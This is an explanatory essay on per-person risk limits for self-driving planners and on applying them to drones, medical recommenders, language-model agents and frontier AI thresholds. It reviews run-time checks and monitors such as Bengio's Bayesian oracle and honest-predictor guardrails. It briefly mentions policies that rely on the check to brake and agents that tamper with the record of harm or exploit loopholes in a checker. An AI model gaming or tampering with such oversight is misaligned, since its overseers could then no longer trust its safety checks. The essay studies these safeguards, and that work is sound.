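Engineers can look in the logs for warning signs such as several interventions for the same cyclist, proposals that move further from the executed path after each intervention, long stops without an obstacle ahead, and hard braking by the vehicles behind. They can also train the policy with the check switched on, so that it learns from the situations that interventions create. The training should penalize each intervention, because otherwise the policy may learn to drive towards the limit and rely on the check to brake.

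### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for systems that learn the whole driving task consists mainly of benchmark results, not safety certificates fit for deployment. It predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner at run time. Two large developers say they use such mechanisms.

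Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that itself uses AI. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and serves as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory violates a limit or risks a collision. Waymo doesn't say what the limits are, how often the layer intervenes or what the car does instead.

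It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a World Decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the plan and the check.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo promotes would also favour Waymo, given its long head start. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that go further towards end-to-end driving, but does not report what checks they apply to their models' output.

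A product brief by the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model alongside a conventional stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. After the safety guardrails, the car's controller receives either a validated plan from the model or a fallback plan, which suggests that the system switches to another plan rather than slightly correcting the model's. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses such a dual stack, with the classical system running in parallel for redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" for its newer driving model, Alpamayo, but doesn't explain them.

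According to NVIDIA's safety report, highly automated vehicles must keep operating safely after a failure until they reach a minimal-risk condition. NVIDIA's work on using learned forecasts to judge the danger of perception failures is still exploratory.

None of these documents gives a risk limit for each road user. The companies may use one internally, or their constraints may protect individuals in another way, but a cyclist can't find out how much risk a Waymo or NVIDIA-equipped car is allowed to impose on them.

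### What an auditor could examine

A constraint in training limits a policy's average risk, while a run-time check applies a limit to each trajectory. In the earlier example with ten cyclists, a policy can pass the tenth one closely and still stay within its average budget. A check with a limit of 0.001 rejects that pass if it estimates the risk correctly and has an acceptable replacement. The check also works in a city with twice as many cyclists, where the average from training may no longer hold.

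A policy trained to avoid risk can slow down well before it reaches the cyclist, whereas a check that looks two seconds ahead may intervene when no good options remain. Training and checking work best together, because a policy that avoids risk produces fewer risky trajectories for the check to miss.

Checking trajectories while driving and training a policy to respect the limit differ most in what an outsider could verify. With a policy like EthicAR, an auditor can read the budget and the cost function but can't find the limit in the trained network. To test whether the policy respects the limit, the auditor has to run it through many scenarios, measure the average risk, and repeat this after each retraining.

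An auditor can test a run-time check without the policy. They could feed it a trajectory that passes a cyclist at 1 metre, then change the cyclist's position, speed or class and see when the check rejects it. If the car records each proposed trajectory with its estimated risks, the limit and any replacement trajectory, the auditor could also see whether the car uses its fallback more often around pedestrians than around other cars. Checking whether the risk estimates are right would take separate evidence on calibration. Retraining the policy leaves the check's rules unchanged but can change which errors reach the check, so the auditor would have to measure the check's miss rate again.

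Waymo and NVIDIA currently give outsiders evidence about the safety of their systems as a whole. Waymo's *safe to deploy* (2025) announces that the company has published its criteria for deciding whether its system is ready. NVIDIA describes a safety case meant to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has assessed the safety management planning for its Level 4 system. To find out how either system treats an individual cyclist, an auditor would also need the definition of risk, the limit for each class of road user, the fallback rule and the intervention records.

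## Applying risk limits to learned AI policies outside driving

Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that their principles may be "of interest for other AI applications beyond autonomous driving". They don't name any, but they expect the question of how much risk society will accept to arise in more and more fields as algorithms and data make risks easier to estimate. The rule carries over easily because a limit on the risk to each person can be stated without mentioning roads. However, the TUM planner can apply the rule only because driving meets five conditions that other uses of AI may not.

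The planner can list possible actions and score each one before the car moves. Its sensors detect most of the people at risk, so it can calculate a separate risk for each of them. Its harm scale is based on records of real crashes. Most consequences follow within seconds, and if every possible action exceeds the limit, the car can usually brake or drop back.

| Condition | Robot or drone among people | System that recommends treatment | Language-model agent |
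|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it can list and score | Yes | Yes, for known treatments | Only the steps it proposes |
| People it can detect and count | Mostly | The patient, but few others | Often not |
| Harm scale based on data | Needs its own injury data | Often, from clinical trials | For few kinds of harm |
| Consequences within seconds | Mostly | No, often months or years | Sometimes |
| Tolerable fallback | Stopping, or landing for a drone | Often none | Refusing, if it hasn't started |

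### Robots and drones

A delivery robot on a pavement is the closest case to a car. It can generate candidate trajectories, forecast where pedestrians will walk, and stop with little disruption. An engineer could therefore reuse most of the TUM method, with the harm formula as the main exception.

Suppose a 1.5 kg drone loses power 30 metres above a 75 kg person. Ignoring air resistance, it hits them at about 24 m/s. The TUM formula multiplies this speed by 1.5/76.5 to get the person's velocity change, which is about 0.5 m/s. That is slightly less than the velocity change of people in a car that hits a cyclist, so the planner would estimate very little harm, although such a blow to the head could kill. The formula treats each party as a single mass, which is reasonable for someone sitting in a car but not for a small object that strikes a skull.

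A drone's planner would also have to calculate collision probability differently, because the main danger to someone below may be a failed motor rather than an error in predicting where they will walk. Since a drone can't simply stop, its planner would have to keep within reach a landing site that meets the risk limit, much as an overtaking car needs a gap it can drop back into.

### Medical treatment

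A system that recommends medical treatment may have better data on harm than a self-driving car does, since clinical trials record how often a treatment leads to complications. But a fixed risk limit is of little use when the patient is already in danger.

Suppose 30 in 100 patients with a certain disease die within a year without surgery. With surgery, 5 in 100 die, 2 from the operation and 3 from the disease. A risk limit of 0.001 rejects both options. The TUM fallback would then correctly choose surgery because it has the lower risk, but the limit would not have helped to choose between them.

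A better limit would compare each option with a baseline, such as no treatment, but the result then depends on what counts as harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a counterfactual account, on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Of every 100 patients, the operation kills 2. If it is equally dangerous whether or not a patient would have survived the disease, about 1.4 of those 2 would otherwise have lived through the year. The probability of counterfactual harm is therefore 0.014, and a limit of 0.001 forbids the surgery. On the causal account, both deaths count as harm because the decision to operate caused them. A limit on the net change in risk allows the surgery, because it lowers the probability of death by 0.25.

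The net change seems the better measure for the patient, especially since a patient, unlike a cyclist being overtaken, can consent. A strict limit makes more sense for people who bear a risk without getting the treatment. For example, prescribing an antibiotic can contribute to resistance that later harms a stranger, but the system cannot identify that person or calculate their share of the risk.

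### Language-model agents

A general-purpose language-model agent can write messages, run programs and use other software for a user. Suppose a user asks it to delete old files from a clinic's server. The agent could propose twenty commands, and a separate program could score them as the TUM planner scores trajectories. The scores would have to include the risk to patients whose records the clinic still needs, but the agent may have no information about them. Any injuries might occur months later, when a doctor looks for a missing record.

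A single AI agent might expose one person to a financial loss and another to a breach of privacy. Crash records provide no common scale for comparing these harms with a physical injury such as a broken leg. Developers could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but they would still need data on how often a given action causes that harm.

Refusing to start is often a tolerable fallback for an agent, although it may harm a user who needs urgent help. Stopping halfway can be worse. If the agent has deleted the old copy of a database before finishing the new one, continuing may be the safest option. A sequence of steps may also be dangerous even if each step looks harmless by itself, such as finding an address, drafting a threat and sending it. A check would have to score the whole plan, which the agent may change after each step.

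### A bound from many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a run-time check that needs no map or traffic forecast. The check estimates the probability that an action leads to harm under many theories of how the world works, and rejects the action if a cautious estimate is too high.

They compare the theories to members of a committee, one of whom is right. If the members simply average their estimates, they may overlook a danger that only the right member sees. If they always adopt the highest estimate, an implausible theory can block everything. The proposed check therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible after the data:

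P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over i in S of P(harm | theory i)

The program forms the set S by ranking the theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the chance that an action injures someone is 0.0001, 0.0008 and 0.03 under each, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.00075, which meets a limit of 0.001. With α = 0.05, S contains the first two theories, and the bound is 0.0008, so the action still meets the limit. With α = 0.01, S contains all three, and the bound rises to 0.03, thirty times the limit.

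In a car, this method would help with forecasts that are too narrow. If standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 metres were both plausible for the cyclist given the data, the planner would use whichever gave the higher risk.

The bound assumes that the true theory is among those considered and had a nonzero prior probability. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with a prior of one in a million and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.00000005. With α that small, so many theories may count as plausible that, for almost any action, at least one of them predicts harm.

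A toy experiment shows the effect of α. An agent chose up to 25 times among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a single reward that was too high caused an explosion and ended the game. With α near 0, the check rejected almost every option, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α near 1, the check rarely intervened and the agent often exploded. The check also usually underestimated the danger of options with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

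Even a check that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1 per choice. Small risks accumulate over repeated choices, as they do for a commuting cyclist, and twenty-five choices at that limit give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. The experiment also had an easy fallback, because if the check rejected all ten options, the game ended without leaving anyone halfway through an operation.

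The method limits the probability of one yes-or-no event defined by the designer. To protect individuals, the designer could define a separate event for each person, such as "this patient suffers a serious injury". The probability of each event is the same quantity as risk in the TUM planner. The arithmetic would be simple, but the designer would still need a list of the people to protect.

A learned program has to estimate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors and how to stop an agent from exploiting loopholes in it. They also discuss an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes a *record* of harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. With a small enough α, the check is likely to keep both theories until then, so it can reject tampering if tampering is harmful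 under the first theory.

### From a bound to an honest predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that predicts but doesn't pursue goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would raise a warning if an action's probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if the action seemed harmful under any reasonable reading of the safety goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this further with a guardrail that compares the predicted probability of harm from giving an answer with that from withholding it. The guardrail withholds the answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by more than a threshold.

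A comparison with doing nothing would suit medical treatment, but a limit on the change in log-odds can allow very different increases in absolute risk. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises them by 0.98. Both stay under a limit of 1, although the second adds 200 times as much risk. A developer who wanted to protect individuals would also need to limit the added probability.

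The main theorem concerns the predictor and not any single answer. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

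These arguments are plausible for a predictor that would have to deceive people repeatedly, but they offer much less protection against ordinary mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data. If those data don't show that a clinic still needs its old files, even a perfect predictor can approve deleting them.

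### A harm budget for a language model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit into training instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

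The cost C is negative for answers that the model considers harmless and positive for harmful ones. A logistic curve converts it into the probability that an answer is harmful:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

This resembles the TUM harm curve, but uses crowdworkers' labels instead of crash injuries. These labels are less reliable than hospital records. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety about 67 per cent of the time, and the cost model trained on data from all rounds misclassified about one answer in seven.

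Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on the cost of every answer, C ≤ 0, similar to a limit on every trajectory. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. They trained the model with a Lagrange multiplier, as in constrained reinforcement learning for driving.

As with EthicAR's budget, the average can be low even if one answer is very harmful. The cost also doesn't record who would be hurt, so an answer that endangers the user can have the same cost as one that helps the user to endanger a neighbour.

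In its own test, the method reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent over three rounds of training, according to crowdworkers. Many of the test prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so neither figure is the rate to expect in ordinary use. The method also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalties for harm. The tests covered only single exchanges, not the longer tasks an agent performs.

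Later work has mostly tried to make the budget more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee any particular probability that the trained model will meet its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to continuing interactions and proves that its two algorithms converge to the best policy within the budget.

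*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds the requirement that constraints hold during training. Some methods collect feedback by running slightly altered versions of the policy, which may be more harmful than the policy itself. The paper's algorithm keeps every version within the constraints with high probability. This would matter for an agent that learns while dealing with real people.

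### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose systems, could also cause harm too large for a limit on any single answer to capture. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits for a company's decision to train or release such a system. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards.

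Other industries provide two models: individual thresholds, which limit each person's risk of death much as R_max limits the risk of serious injury, and societal thresholds, which limit the probability of one event that kills many people. A system released worldwide would need both, because a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a billion people could mean a thousand separate deaths or a small chance of one enormous disaster.

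Regulators agree much less on societal thresholds than on individual ones. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the accepted probability ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and countries, a factor of 100,000. A developer who copied a threshold from another industry could therefore justify a wide range of figures.

The company would usually estimate the risk itself, using a model of how a capability leads to harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking an attack into stages and asking different assessors about each. This makes it harder to steer the result, but errors at each stage multiply. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an attacker who reaches a stage completes it with probability 0.2 without AI and 0.3 with it. AI then raises the probability of success from 0.2⁵ to 0.3⁵, an increase of about 0.0021. If the assessors estimate 0.25 instead of 0.3, the increase is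 only about 0.0007. Few experts could tell 0.25 from 0.3, yet that difference determines whether the estimated increase exceeds a threshold of 0.001.

Companies can each meet a threshold for the *increase* in risk and still exceed it together. If the threshold is 0.001 and ten companies each add 0.0005, the total increase is 0.005. A company might also count its competitors' systems as part of the existing danger, and so treat their recklessness as a reason to accept more risk.

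For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This is sensible while risk estimates are so uncertain, but it gives the public no clear limit on the risk companies impose. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define when severe risks would be intolerable. They could base the definition on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures.

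*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI developers still rely on capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer had not defined terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable". It urged the company to state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

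The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for errors in testing and for later gains in capability. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code accepts a risk estimate in the form of a probability distribution or a score such as "moderate". An outsider can't check whether a risk scored as "moderate" is below a numerical limit such as 0.001.

### Auditable numbers and missing victims

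An explicit risk limit gives an auditor something specific to dispute. If a company says in advance that it accepts a probability of 0.001, it can't later claim that an estimate of 0.004 was acceptable all along. The auditor can also ask what changes if the harm scale includes financial loss, or if α is 0.01 instead of 0.05. Without a number, the company still accepts some risk, but outsiders can't tell how much or compare it with the benefits.

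The numerical limit also gives companies a motive to keep their risk estimates low. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty in these estimates, and suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. But Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have often chosen and paid their "external" assessors, and that some developers could veto the publication of negative results. Assessors in that position may check the arithmetic without questioning the assumptions.

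An auditor can test the assumptions behind a delivery robot's risk estimate by counting near misses. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable history, and it is hard even to say what a risk estimate for discrimination should measure. Ziosi and colleagues caution that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision. A company that reports a risk of 0.0007 should therefore publish the range of plausible values and the evidence behind it. If that range runs from 0.00001 to 0.1, the estimate can't show whether the risk is below a limit of 0.001.

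People missing from the calculation are a harder problem, because a wider range still leaves them out. Suppose an agent's log shows a 0.0002 risk of injury to its user, but the same action exposes 10,000 people it hasn't identified to a risk of 0.0005 each. On average, the action would injure five of them. It would look safe in the log, and it would stay within a limit of 0.001 per person even if the log listed everyone. The agent would also need a limit on total risk, and someone would have to estimate how many people its actions could affect.

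Where nobody can make that estimate, developers can restrict the agent's actions directly. They could require human approval before it deletes records, transfers money or contacts strangers, and give it only the access a task needs. Such rules are cruder than a risk limit and will sometimes block harmless actions. But an auditor can verify them without trusting an invented probability, and the logs of blocked and approved actions may eventually supply the data for a better estimate.
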